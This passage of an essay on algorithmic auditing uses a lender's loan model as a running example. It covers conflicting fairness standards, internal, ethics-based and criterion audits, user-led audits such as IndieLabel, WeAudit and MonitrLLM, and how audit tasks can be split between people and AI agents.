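The managers' question doesn't specify what the auditor should examine. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, in *The algorithm audit*, point out that the harm from a loan risk tool may depend less on statistical bias in the tool than on how a loan officer uses it. The auditor could examine the model's recommendations or the officers' decisions, and might reach different conclusions. Brown and colleagues suggest that she first establish what the audit is for and how people use the algorithm, then list everyone whose interests it could affect. She then scores the algorithm on metrics such as accuracy, explainability and potential for abuse, and records in a matrix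 how much each metric matters to each interest. A poor score for explainability matters a great deal to the baker, who wants to contest a refusal, but hardly at all to a saver who wants the lender to stay solvent. Tests can supply much of the evidence for the scores, but somebody has to decide which interests and metrics to include in the matrix and how much each metric matters to each interest.

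To select cases, an auditor has to decide which applicants to group together. Brown and colleagues warn against treating a category such as "loan applicants" as uniform, since the same algorithm can affect people within it very differently. Suppose 400 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have been self-employed for less than two years. A random sample of 250 files would include only about ten of them, too few to reveal much. To decide to sample more of them, the auditor has to suspect that the algorithm has a problem with this group before she has evidence of it.

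Even a simple selection rate depends on how the auditor defines "selected". Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An auditor who counts everybody on the list as selected would miss this difference.

Once the auditor has the results, she has to judge whether they matter. A bank with 500,000 applicants in each of two groups could easily establish that a gap of half a percentage point in approval rates was not due to chance, but the gap might still be trivial. With 50 applicants in each group, a gap of 15 points could be due to chance, but it would be serious if it were real.

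Some errors are worse than others. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) discuss a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. They argue that choosing whether to reduce false alarms or missed cases requires stating the organisation's or the team's values.

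Finally, somebody has to choose a remedy. If the model refuses too many self-employed applicants, the lender could add a field for unusual costs, send these applications to officers, or lower the cut-off and accept more defaults. The first option relies on applicants' own accounts, the second takes officers' time and the third costs money. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that an audit can give decision-makers useful information but doesn't determine how they should act on it.

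### Two standards that conflict

The choice of standard can determine the result of an audit before testing begins. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two districts, Hillside and Riverside, apply for loans. In Hillside 800 would repay, and in Riverside 600 would. In both districts, the model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
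|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, but would default | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Total approved | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |

The model passes if fairness means equal error rates, because the approval rate among people who would repay is the same in both districts, and so is the rate among people who would default. But overall approval rates differ by 14 percentage points between the districts, so the model fails if fairness means equal approval rates, which researchers call demographic parity.

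Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a district's applicants who would repay, *t* the share of these whom the model approves, and *u* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Then

*approval rate = pt + (1 − p)u = u + p(t − u)*

If *t* and *u* are the same in both districts, the gap in approval rates is

*(p₁ − p₂)(t − u)*

which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. The gap is zero only if the districts have the same repayment rate, or if *t* equals *u*. In the second case, the model would approve people who are going to default as readily as people who are going to repay, so it would be useless.

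The lender could equalise approval rates by lowering the cut-off for Riverside until it approves 760 people there too. Suppose that 585 of them would repay and 175 would default. Compared with the original rule, 45 more creditworthy people get a loan, and 95 more people default. Creditworthy applicants also have a better chance of approval in Riverside (97.5 per cent) than in Hillside (90 per cent). The lender could instead raise the cut-off for Hillside until it approves only 620 people there, of whom 605 would repay. That would also equalise approval rates, but it would refuse 115 more creditworthy people in Hillside without helping anyone in Riverside.

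Mökander and colleagues describe several definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity, as mutually exclusive, which is slightly too strong. Equality of opportunity usually means that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in each group, so it doesn't limit how many would-be defaulters the lender approves. The lender could meet both definitions by keeping that chance at 90 per cent and approving 760 people in each district, which would mean approving 220 of Riverside's 400 would-be defaulters. Few lenders would want to do this, and it might not be good for the borrowers. The mathematics rules out some combinations, but a person still has to choose among the rest.

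Facts about the districts can help an auditor choose a standard. If Riverside's repayment rate is low because the lender has charged higher interest there for years, equal error rates look less fair. The auditor might also be tempted to choose the standard that is easier to check. She can calculate approval rates from the log in an afternoon, but she can't calculate error rates directly, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

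### Employees, outsiders and the organisation's own principles

The main models of auditing give these choices to different people. Raji and colleagues give much of the work to a dedicated team of the company's own employees, who examine a system before launch and compare it with the company's declared principles. Their audit has five stages:

1. In scoping, auditors review what the system is for and whom it might harm, with little interaction with the system itself.
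2. In mapping, they identify who built each part and interview the people involved. They also begin a list of possible failures, using a method borrowed from safety engineering.
3. In artifact collection, they gather documents about the data, the model and the development process. If documents are missing, they may ask the product team to write them.
4. In testing, they test the system, giving priority to the risks they have identified.
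5. In reflection, they consider the results against the company's principles.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Although the stakes look low, the detector's failures would fall more heavily on people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. Auditors wouldn't see this in an overall accuracy figure unless somebody thought to ask who smiles differently. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The example shows how an auditor might discover a harm, but not how often real auditors would, because the booth is imaginary.

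Ethics-based auditing, the subject of the 2021 paper by Mökander and colleagues, is a structured check of whether a person, an organisational unit or a system has behaved consistently with relevant principles. It covers what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. The organisation can adopt principles from a body such as the OECD or write its own. This allows for reasonable disagreement about ethics, but it also gives the organisation considerable control over the result. If the lender's principle were "the same cut-off for everyone", the auditor could confirm that the lender had followed it without comparing Hillside with Riverside. Mökander and colleagues recognise a similar danger in "ethics shopping", in which an organisation mixes principles from different sources to justify what it already does. They say auditing leads to good outcomes only when combined with justifiable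 values and sincere intentions, which an auditor can't supply.

The 2023 paper by Mökander and colleagues deals with large language models, which one company often builds and many others put to use. It proposes audits at three layers:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its quality controls and how it allocates responsibility.
- A model audit examines the language model after its initial training but before release.
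- An application audit examines a product built on the model.

Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements. The model audit might show that the model often misreads irregular income. The auditor of the lender's product would then know to test it on self-employed applicants, and could report her findings to the model's developer. Without the model audit, the lender might blame its own software for a fault in the model. But if the officers trusted the summaries too much, probably only the application audit would reveal it.

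Mökander and colleagues want independent outsiders to carry out all three audits, with active help from the developer. At the first two layers, the auditors ask open-ended questions about risk. At the application layer, they can also check whether the product meets predefined requirements. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should appoint the auditors and how to make sure somebody acts on the findings.

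### How much discretion do fixed criteria remove?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against published standards. Lam and colleagues propose a similar "criterion audit" for algorithms, in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets public, verifiable criteria derived from a law or another standard. The criteria should let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion on each point.

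Usually the company tests its own system and submits the evidence. The auditor decides whether the evidence satisfies each criterion and then checks that it is truthful, for example by watching the company's staff repeat a calculation. She publishes the result and certifies whether the system has passed. Lam and colleagues favour this arrangement partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge them. They accept that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. The risk of rubber-stamping is a serious drawback of their approach, because a company that chooses its own data and tests has many opportunities to make its system look good.

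They developed criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, whose final rule took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the lender's two districts were groups of job applicants, Riverside's ratio would be 62 divided by 76, or about 0.82.

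Eight of Lam and colleagues' 14 criteria concern these calculations. The other six go beyond what the law explicitly requires. Three of them cover whether the company has made somebody accountable for bias and whether that person has done the job, and the other three cover whether the company has assessed the risks.

Fixed criteria remove some of the auditor's discretion. She can't replace impact ratios with a measure that makes her client look better. But one criterion requires "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", so she must decide what is appropriate. Another requires the company to define a positive outcome, and she must judge whether the company was right to choose, say, interviews rather than job offers. The people who wrote the criteria also made choices, which companies may try to influence in their own favour. Lam and colleagues regard critical judgement as fundamental to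 their method, but say that auditors mostly learn it on the job.

A more basic weakness of Local Law 144 is that it doesn't require a tool to pass the audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws against discrimination. The EU's rules under its Digital Services Act are stricter in this respect, because they require auditors of large online platforms to give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", so readers at least learn what the auditor concluded.

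Lam and colleagues also warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor likely to be lenient. Suppose one auditor asks how many candidates from each group reached the first page of results, and another accepts the bare ratios. A company with something to hide would prefer the second, and auditors who want its business have a reason to ask fewer questions. The result can be "audit-washing", where an audit distracts people from the harms it was supposed to prevent, or even excuses them.

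Everyone who wrote the paper works for a company that sells audits under this law. They know the incentives from experience, which makes their criticism of their own industry somewhat more credible. But they might also benefit if regulators demanded more thorough audits by accredited firms. The paper also doesn't measure how often opinion shopping happens.

The models give the main decisions to the following people.

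| Model | Who examines the system | Who sets the standard | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues' internal audit | A dedicated team of employees, with help from developers and outside experts | The company, through its declared principles | The company, which may abandon the system |
| Ethics-based auditing | An auditor with operational independence, who may belong to the organisation | The organisation, or a body whose principles it adopts | The organisation's decision-makers |
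| Three-layered audit | Outside auditors, with the developer's help | Partly the auditors, through open-ended questions about risk, and partly whoever sets the requirements for the application | Left open |
| Criterion audit | A trained outside auditor who checks the company's evidence | Lawmakers or standard-setters, and the people who turn their rules into criteria | Regulators, the company and members of the public who read the result |

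### When nobody qualified has the task

Even an audit plan that assigns every task can assign some to the wrong people. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, mostly systems for detecting fraud or predicting who would need support. Developers often ended up making decisions about fairness. One programme manager said that on error rates and bias they "rely on the technical teams' judgment". A product owner with a technical background said of bias analysis that "even as an expert I sometimes don't understand it".

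One developer who worked on fraud detection asked whether a person the system had apparently flagged correctly was really a fraudster or had just been unable to fill in the forms properly. A data scientist can count such cases, but someone who knows the benefit system and its claimants is better placed to interpret them. Citizens were largely absent from the process. A later section covers what the people affected can find for themselves.

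Dankloff and colleagues turned these observations into the PARTS model, which stands for phase, actor, role, task and skill. It also records the information people need to exchange. Each task requires certain roles and skills at a certain phase, and the analyst can mark any of these elements as missing. For the lender's choice between equal approval rates and equal error rates, a chart might look like this:

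| Element | What the task requires | What the lender has |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Before development | After the first complaint |
| Role | Policy-maker | Missing |
| Actor | A member of the credit committee | A data scientist |
| Skill | Understanding the trade-off and its effects on borrowers | Understanding the trade-off |
| Information exchange | Default and refusal figures for each district, discussed with branch staff | Missing |

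The chart shows that hiring a better data scientist wouldn't solve the problem, but not which standard the committee should choose or whether its members would understand the figures.

The interviews show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are. Developers came up 189 times, end users 107 times and policy-makers 92 times. These counts are a poor measure of influence because they include remarks that somebody was absent. Dankloff and colleagues built the model partly to deal with this problem.

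### What a review of 58 documents found

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) found similar confusion about who does what in a broader survey, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They looked for work on "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems and with the people around them. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why integration matters. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in dealing with the resulting errors. The fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool was also an integration problem, because the database queries passed wrong values to the model. An auditor who tested the model alone with correct data would have missed it.

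In November 2024, Davis and colleagues collected 4,259 documents, of which 58 met their criteria. They recorded who had a significant role in each audit.

| Role | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Developers | 46.6% |
| Auditors | 44.8% |
| Domain experts | 44.8% |
| End users | 39.7% |
| Outside vendors | 25.9% |
| Policymakers | 17.2% |
| System operators | 13.8% |
| Management | 10.3% |

A document can count towards several roles, and nearly two-thirds of the documents describe audits in which people in different roles share responsibility. This can improve the audit. In one study of an AI system for radiology, the researchers recommended that a radiologist, who would understand the scans, and a data scientist, who would understand the model, review every case in which the system had failed together. But when responsibility is shared, it is often unclear who leads the audit and who answers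 for its conclusions.

Davis and colleagues compare these audits with those in aerospace, where outside auditors have defined qualifications and work to an established standard. Most of the 58 documents had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 qualities to assess. Technical performance appeared in 69.0 per cent of them, while oversight, meaning whether people have and use clear authority to make decisions about the system, appeared in 6.9 per cent.

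These are shares of publications, so they don't show what companies do in practice. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and only about three concerned finance. A lender looking here for guidance would still find many methods for testing its model, but little agreement on who should judge the results.

### Does auditing avoid the weaknesses of reviewing single cases?

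An important advantage of an audit is that it can reveal patterns across many cases. Raji and colleagues cite an outside audit of facial analysis systems that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. An auditor can also spend a week on a question that an officer deciding individual cases has to answer before the next applicant arrives.

But an auditor usually arrives after the harm has begun. Suppose a software update causes the lender to refuse 20 creditworthy people a month. If this happens just after the annual audit, the lender will refuse 240 before the next one. Monthly checks would limit the number to about 20, if they could detect so few wrongful refusals. Mökander and colleagues similarly argue that language models need some continuous monitoring after release, because a one-off audit can't anticipate how they will behave later.

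Auditors can also rubber-stamp, for example by accepting a risk assessment because it is long and neatly presented. An auditor who sees only the documents the company chooses to give her may have few grounds to disagree.

How much an auditor can discover depends on her access. With public information alone, she could find out what the lender says about its model. With access to the model, she could change the baker's income by £1,000 and see whether the recommendation changes. With the same access as the developers, she could also learn which past loans they used to fit the model and why it has no field for building work. Davis and colleagues mention an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors couldn't get access to the others. They also cite an audit of AI development at AstraZeneca, where dependence on outside suppliers for training data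 and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

The people with the best access to a system are often the least independent. Employees can see the training data but may hesitate to embarrass their managers. Outsiders can criticise more easily, but a company can restrict what they see. The facial analysis audit shows that outsiders can sometimes find serious faults from a system's outputs alone. Lam and colleagues, however, don't count work without adequate access as an audit, because such work can expose a fault but can't give much assurance that a system is sound.

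As a compromise, employees can document the system as they build and test it, and outsiders can check their records. Raji et al. and Lam et al. both allow for this. It works only if the records are honest and the outsiders can afford to lose the client. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the same client other services, legal liability for false assurance and letting the government choose the auditor. These would reduce the auditor's incentive to be lenient but wouldn't give the auditor access to anything the company had hidden.

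Even a well-informed and independent auditor usually can't change the model. Mökander and colleagues warn that managers may ignore an internal audit's recommendations if these threaten the business. Managers are often the ones who could order a remedy, but management had a significant role in only about one in ten of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed. Lam and colleagues address this by asking for evidence that the person accountable for bias can influence changes to the product. A job description is weak evidence of that influence. An auditor would learn more by asking for an example of a release this person delayed and what the delay cost the company.

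## What can the people affected find that experts miss?

Even with full access to the lender's records, an auditor must suspect a problem before she can test for it. The baker and other shopkeepers on the same street may have suspected it for months. In a user-engaged audit, people who use a system or are affected by it look for its failures. Some audits begin when customers compare their experiences online, and others when a company or researcher recruits people to search.

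### Failures that turn up in daily use

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen and colleagues describe how people detect, understand and interrogate harmful behaviour in systems they use day to day. They argue that users, even those who don't know how the algorithm works, can find problems that more centrally organised audits miss.

One of their successes involved Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool. In 2020, users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They tested it with other images and posted evidence for and against the suspicion, building on each other's results. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested the tool for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none.

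Some failures appear only when people use a system in ways nobody planned. Suppose the lender's online form has one box for business income, and applicants who run two businesses enter only the larger income. The model then works as its designers intended and the log looks normal, but any of these applicants could quickly explain the problem.

Users are less good at establishing how common a failure is. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, mention Apple Card customers who reported gender bias in their credit limits. Customers can compare limits with each other, but they need the lender's records to check whether men and women with similar finances were treated differently. The people who come forward may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the lender approves 100 self-employed applicants and refuses 100. If half of the refused and a tenth of the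 approved answer an online survey, 50 of the 60 replies will come from people it refused. The refusal rate among respondents would be 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among all the applicants. Once someone has told an auditor where to look, she can use the lender's records to correct this error.

### How people search

DeVos and colleagues studied how people without technical training find these problems. In late 2020, they asked 23 participants to search Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers began with searches they expected to give biased results, such as "librarian", which returned mostly white women. Participants usually spotted the expected bias and often noticed others. Many saw, for instance, that pictures of weddings left out disabled people.

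Participants then kept a diary for 14 days, and 22 of them submitted a total of 160 reports. They found 86 of the problems by searching for them and came across the other 74 in the course of ordinary use. From all this, DeVos and colleagues built a model with three stages, which can occur in any order:

- Search inspiration is how people get ideas about where to look, often from their own experience of prejudice.
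- Sensemaking is how they interpret what they have found and judge whether it is biased or harmful.
- Remediation covers what they do about it, or would like somebody else to do.

What people already know and believe, including their theories about how the algorithm works, affects every stage, as do the platform's features. An image search displays dozens of results together, which makes a skew easy to see, and its autocomplete suggests what to try next. The baker, by contrast, gets one letter about one application, and she can't resubmit the application with a different postcode to see what happens. Most of the evidence for user-engaged audits comes from systems that people can query as often as they like, so it may not apply well to lending.

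In the last part of the study, groups of three to five participants discussed some of the reports and wrote one up together. DeVos and colleagues consider this collective work invaluable, but the first group took so long to review 11 reports that later groups received six.

The reports also varied in how useful they would have been to a company. Of the 160, 126 explained in writing why the behaviour was harmful, 84 gave some indication that an algorithm was involved, and 77 did both. The researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they weren't sure about, which made sense for a study of how people search. A company that did the same would have to follow up or discard about half of the reports it received.

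### From 20 ratings to thousands

A single user can review only a limited number of cases, so it is hard for her to show that a failure is systematic. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool meant to solve this problem. (Michelle Lam, who led this work, is not the Lam behind the criterion audit for New York's hiring law.) People use IndieLabel to audit Perspective API, a widely used system that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers use the scores to label comments, reject them or send them to a human moderator.

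Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the procedure:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and acceptable.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how she would rate a much larger set. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique familiar from film recommendations, which infers one person's opinions from those of people with similar tastes. Here the other people are the annotators who rated comments for the system's own training data.
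3. She chooses a topic from a menu, or defines one with her own keywords. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree with her predicted ratings and where they differ.
4. She reads the comments, selects examples and writes notes on why each is or isn't toxic. The result is a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

This procedure treats the user's opinion as the standard, and the tool looks for places where the system departs from it. In a test, 17 people without technical training found problems that earlier expert audits had identified. They also raised some that had received little attention, such as Perspective under-flagging veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and over-flagging slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. The study compared their findings with past audits, so it doesn't show that 17 users would find more than a new team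 of experts given the same tool.

The predictions save a lot of work, but they can be wrong. Suppose the user would disagree with Perspective about 500 of 10,000 comments, and the tool predicts her opinion correctly nine times in ten. It will show her 450 real disagreements and 950 comments on which she agrees with Perspective, so about two-thirds of the disagreements it shows would be mistakes about her opinion. She can discard these because she reads the comments before reporting them, provided she doesn't start to trust the tool's predictions of her opinion. She is unlikely to notice the 50 real disagreements that the tool missed.

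The tool's errors probably won't be spread evenly, because collaborative filtering works best for people who resemble the annotators. If hardly any annotators belonged to the community that reclaimed a slur, the tool has little data for predicting how a member of that community would rate comments that use it. It may therefore be least accurate for the people whose judgement the audit most needs. Rating more comments and recruiting more varied annotators would both help. Predictions also can't reproduce the discussions in DeVos and colleagues' workshops, where people asked each other questions and worked out together what a report meant.

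### Reports that a company can use

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried involving users in audits. The practitioners wanted to learn how users experience failures and what their own teams had overlooked. They also wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work within their companies, which suggests that knowing about a problem was not always enough to get it fixed.

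They had trouble finding people with the relevant identities and experience, and giving them a reason to take part. They also found it hard to decide how much guidance to give, because users may search unproductively without any but may reproduce the team's blind spots if they get too much. For example, if the lender asks customers only whether its refusal letters are clear, it won't learn about the missing field for building work.

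WeAudit, which Deng and other researchers designed with users and practitioners, is for auditing systems that generate images from text. It is meant to provide structure while leaving the search to the user, and it divides the work into two cycles. In the Investigate cycle, the user tries prompts that might produce something harmful and inspects the results. In the Deliberate cycle, she reflects on a harmful output and reports what she found.

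Suppose the lender uses an image generator for its advertisements. A customer types "successful business owner", then "struggling business owner", and notices that the people in the second set of images are much older. She considers whom this might harm and why, and writes her reasoning down for the team responsible. While writing, she may think of another prompt to try, which takes her back to the Investigate phase. This process should produce fewer bare screenshots and more reports that explain the harm. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents to the same two phases.

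The Modular Oversight Methodology gives developers more control. In *Modular oversight methodology*, Kyriakou and Otterbacher (2024) propose that developers recruit a varied crowd through small online tasks and ask them how they see the system's behaviour. The framework combines numerical and written responses, and developers can adapt it to their field. It is meant for outputs that have no agreed right answer.

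Part of the inspiration comes from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester may still know how two outputs should relate. For example, the lender may not know the ideal reply to a customer who has missed a payment, but its chatbot should presumably be as polite to a cleaner as to a surgeon. Software can generate both replies, and the crowd can say whether one sounds more condescending.

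Kyriakou and Otterbacher call their crowd a "society in the loop". In Rahwan's proposal, however, society would settle the system's trade-offs, while their crowd shares its perceptions and the developers decide what to do about them. Their position paper is a first step and offers no evidence yet that developers who follow its approach build fairer systems.

### What counts as a failure?

WeAudit and the crowd framework are general-purpose, but some communities may need tools built around their own idea of a good answer. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi's public schools are adopting AI quickly and also have a mandate to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

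One example is ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, in which the islanders welcomed him at first, tensions grew, and his visit "ended tragically" with his death. The account left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of native Hawaiians. Someone who checked each sentence for accuracy might have passed it. A reader had to know what was missing, and why it matters to native Hawaiians, to see what was wrong.

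The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, indicate whether it reflected a Western narrative or Native Hawaiian experience, and let them flag problems. They cared about the genealogy of a source, meaning where the knowledge came from and how it was passed down, which the links an ordinary AI system attaches to an answer may not show. Genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should do the auditing, rather than isolated individuals. Their workshops produced designs, so we don't yet know whether busy teachers would use the tools or find more errors with them. These particular designs may also not suit other places.

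*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects evidence companies often lack about what a person was trying to do and whether it worked. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes it, states its purpose, explains how it went, rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5 and attaches a link to the full text. She can view or delete her reports at any time.

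In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1 per cent of the conversations failed to do what the student wanted. Both figures would be possible if, for example, students gave an average of 4.6 to conversations that worked and 2.8 to those that failed. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would miss the failures.

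Conversations with several exchanges failed at 2.5 times the rate of those with only one. Harder tasks probably take longer, so this doesn't show that long conversations cause failure. But a company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement may be counting people who are struggling to get an answer.

The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1 per cent isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. The pilot was also less community-led than the design allows. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own notes or rating indicated one, but they chose the categories of analysis based on their own priorities. Another community could change the questions on the form.

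### Who takes part, and what it costs them

Volunteers differ from the population that a system affects. In DeVos and colleagues' study, nobody who filled in the form to express interest described themselves as "very conservative", and twice as many women as men took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled it in. The researchers found it easier than expected to recruit people from marginalised groups, perhaps because the subject mattered more to them. Their participation helps to find harms to those groups, but an audit like this could overlook harms to people who did not volunteer.

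Much of the work is also badly paid or unpaid. The Twitter users who tested the cropping tool were paid nothing, though an auditor would have charged for the same work. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per diary report up to a maximum of $30, but participants submitted more than seven reports on average, so many wrote some reports for free. The students who tested MonitrLLM entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards. The prizes came to less than $1.50 per report, and at least 20 of the 26 students won nothing. Low pay may be acceptable in a short pilot, but a lender that relied on it would hear mostly from people with time to spare.

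The work can also be distressing. Auditing a hate-speech filter means reading hate speech, and the people it targets are often the best qualified to judge it. Allies from outside the targeted group could do some of the work, which would also make recruitment easier, but they may miss things that members of the group would notice.

Taking part carries another risk for some communities. Zhao and colleagues describe concerns about data sovereignty, the principle that a community should own and control its data. If Hawaiian teachers correct an AI system's account of a traditional story, the company could use the corrections to train its next model and give the community nothing in return.

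### When the auditors disagree

Deng and colleagues' interviewees recognised that summarising hundreds of judgements by majority vote could hide the biases an audit is meant to find. Suppose 100 people assess a message that the lender's chatbot sends to customers in debt. Eight of them have been bankrupt, and seven of those eight find the message humiliating, as do five of the other 92. Only 12 per cent object overall, so a majority vote would clear the message. If the lender separates the two groups, it sees that 88 per cent of those who have been bankrupt object, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

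Separating the groups works only if the lender knows which differences matter. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that no single demographic variable or experience determined how people interpreted toxic comments. Only half of the participants agreed with Perspective on comments it rated as 90 per cent likely to be toxic.

People with a similar stake in the question can also disagree. Some of IndieLabel's participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a comment used it to insult somebody, while others thought the word had no place in their community at all. Members of a community may also disagree about a slur it has reclaimed, especially when nothing in a post indicates who wrote it or why. One auditor from each group would therefore not be enough, because she would be taken as speaking for members of her group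 who disagree with her.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification* suggests adjusting the threshold for individuals or groups, so that a comment could be hidden from one reader and visible to another. This is a good solution where people can have different versions of a system. It doesn't help a lender choose its cut-off, because the same lending rule has to apply to applicants who disagree about it.

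### Being consulted and having power

In most of these projects, the people affected have a good deal of say over what to look for but little over what happens next.

| Project | Who chooses what to look for | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday auditing of Twitter's cropping tool | Users | Twitter |
| IndieLabel | The user, through her choice of topics | Perspective's developers |
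| WeAudit | The user, through her prompts | The team behind the image generator |
| Modular Oversight Methodology | Developers | Developers |
| Tools proposed in Hawaiʻi | Teachers | The AI company, though teachers can keep an answer out of the classroom |
| MonitrLLM | The community that runs it, but mainly researchers in the pilot | The company behind the chatbot |

A customer who notices the missing field has knowledge the lender needs, but she lacks the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Even sympathetic practitioners may be unable to help her. Those interviewed by Deng and colleagues worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal problems, and described profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups.

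Companies can also limit what people report. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a workshop on bias bounties, schemes that invite the public to find biases in a system. Queer participants pointed out that some platforms' community guidelines restrict discussion of sexuality, which might prevent people from reporting biases against queer people. They also feared that the people who control a bounty would spend money only on problems that affect themselves.

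Users can report problems without going through the company. The public version of IndieLabel sends reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, which an independent organisation runs. But Stanford HAI acknowledges that if the developer refuses to act, an outside audit has to rely on public pressure. That may work against a social network whose users can post the evidence for millions to see, but applicants refused by a small lender would find it harder to attract attention.

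A lender that wanted to give customers some power could pay a panel of borrowers and rejected applicants to report patterns they notice. The lender could promise to test each pattern against its records and publish the result, with its reasons for acting or not. The panel would still only be advising, but it would have power over the remedy if it could suspend a feature, such as the chatbot's messages to people in debt, until the lender had fixed it.

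There are reasons to limit that power. Panel members might disagree as sharply as IndieLabel's users did, and those who turn up might not represent the rest. Other people would also bear the consequences of some remedies. Refused applicants might well vote for a lower cut-off, but savers would share the losses if more borrowers defaulted, and some of the new borrowers would have debts they couldn't repay. A veto over humiliating messages raises fewer of these problems, because the people who receive the messages bear most of the harm.

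## How much of an audit can be handed to AI?

The lender's chatbot might send 50,000 messages a year, far more than any panel of borrowers could read. Some companies therefore use language models as auditors. In fully automated testing, a model writes test messages, sends them to the system and grades the replies.

Park and colleagues accept that automated testing is fast, but argue that it leaves out human judgement where an audit needs it. Automated testers can overlook harms specific to a field such as lending, and they may share the blind spots of the models they test. They are also unreliable at deciding whether a reply is harmful, which can depend on who asked and what that person will do with the answer.

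### Dividing up the work

Their alternative, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), splits an audit into six activities and decides for each how far AI should be involved. If an activity is automated, an AI agent does it and nobody reviews each output. If it is augmented, the agent proposes something and a person decides. If it is reserved, a person does it without an agent's help. An audit of the lender's chatbot would look like this:

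| Phase | Activity | AI involvement | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Explore | Augmented | An agent suggests test messages, which the auditor can use, edit or ignore |
| Investigate | Inspect | Reserved | The auditor reads the chatbot's reply and decides whether to continue |
| Deliberate | Reflect | Augmented | An agent called the Detector flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
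| Deliberate | Report | Augmented | An agent drafts a report, which the auditor edits and submits |
| Interpret | Synthesize | Automated | An agent groups the reports from many audits |
| Interpret | Review | Reserved | The staff responsible for the chatbot decide which findings matter |

Park and colleagues added a third phase, Interpret, to WeAudit's two phases for the staff who have to act on the findings. They based the three-phase division on earlier research and 15 meetings with three practitioners over four months, and they accept that other divisions are possible.

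An agent can still influence the reserved activities. Staff review the findings in groups that an agent has made. If the agent spreads complaints about irregular income over several groups, staff may not notice that the complaints share a cause. The design reduces this risk by letting staff open any group and read the original conversations. It also shows both verdicts where the auditor and the Detector disagreed.

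### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

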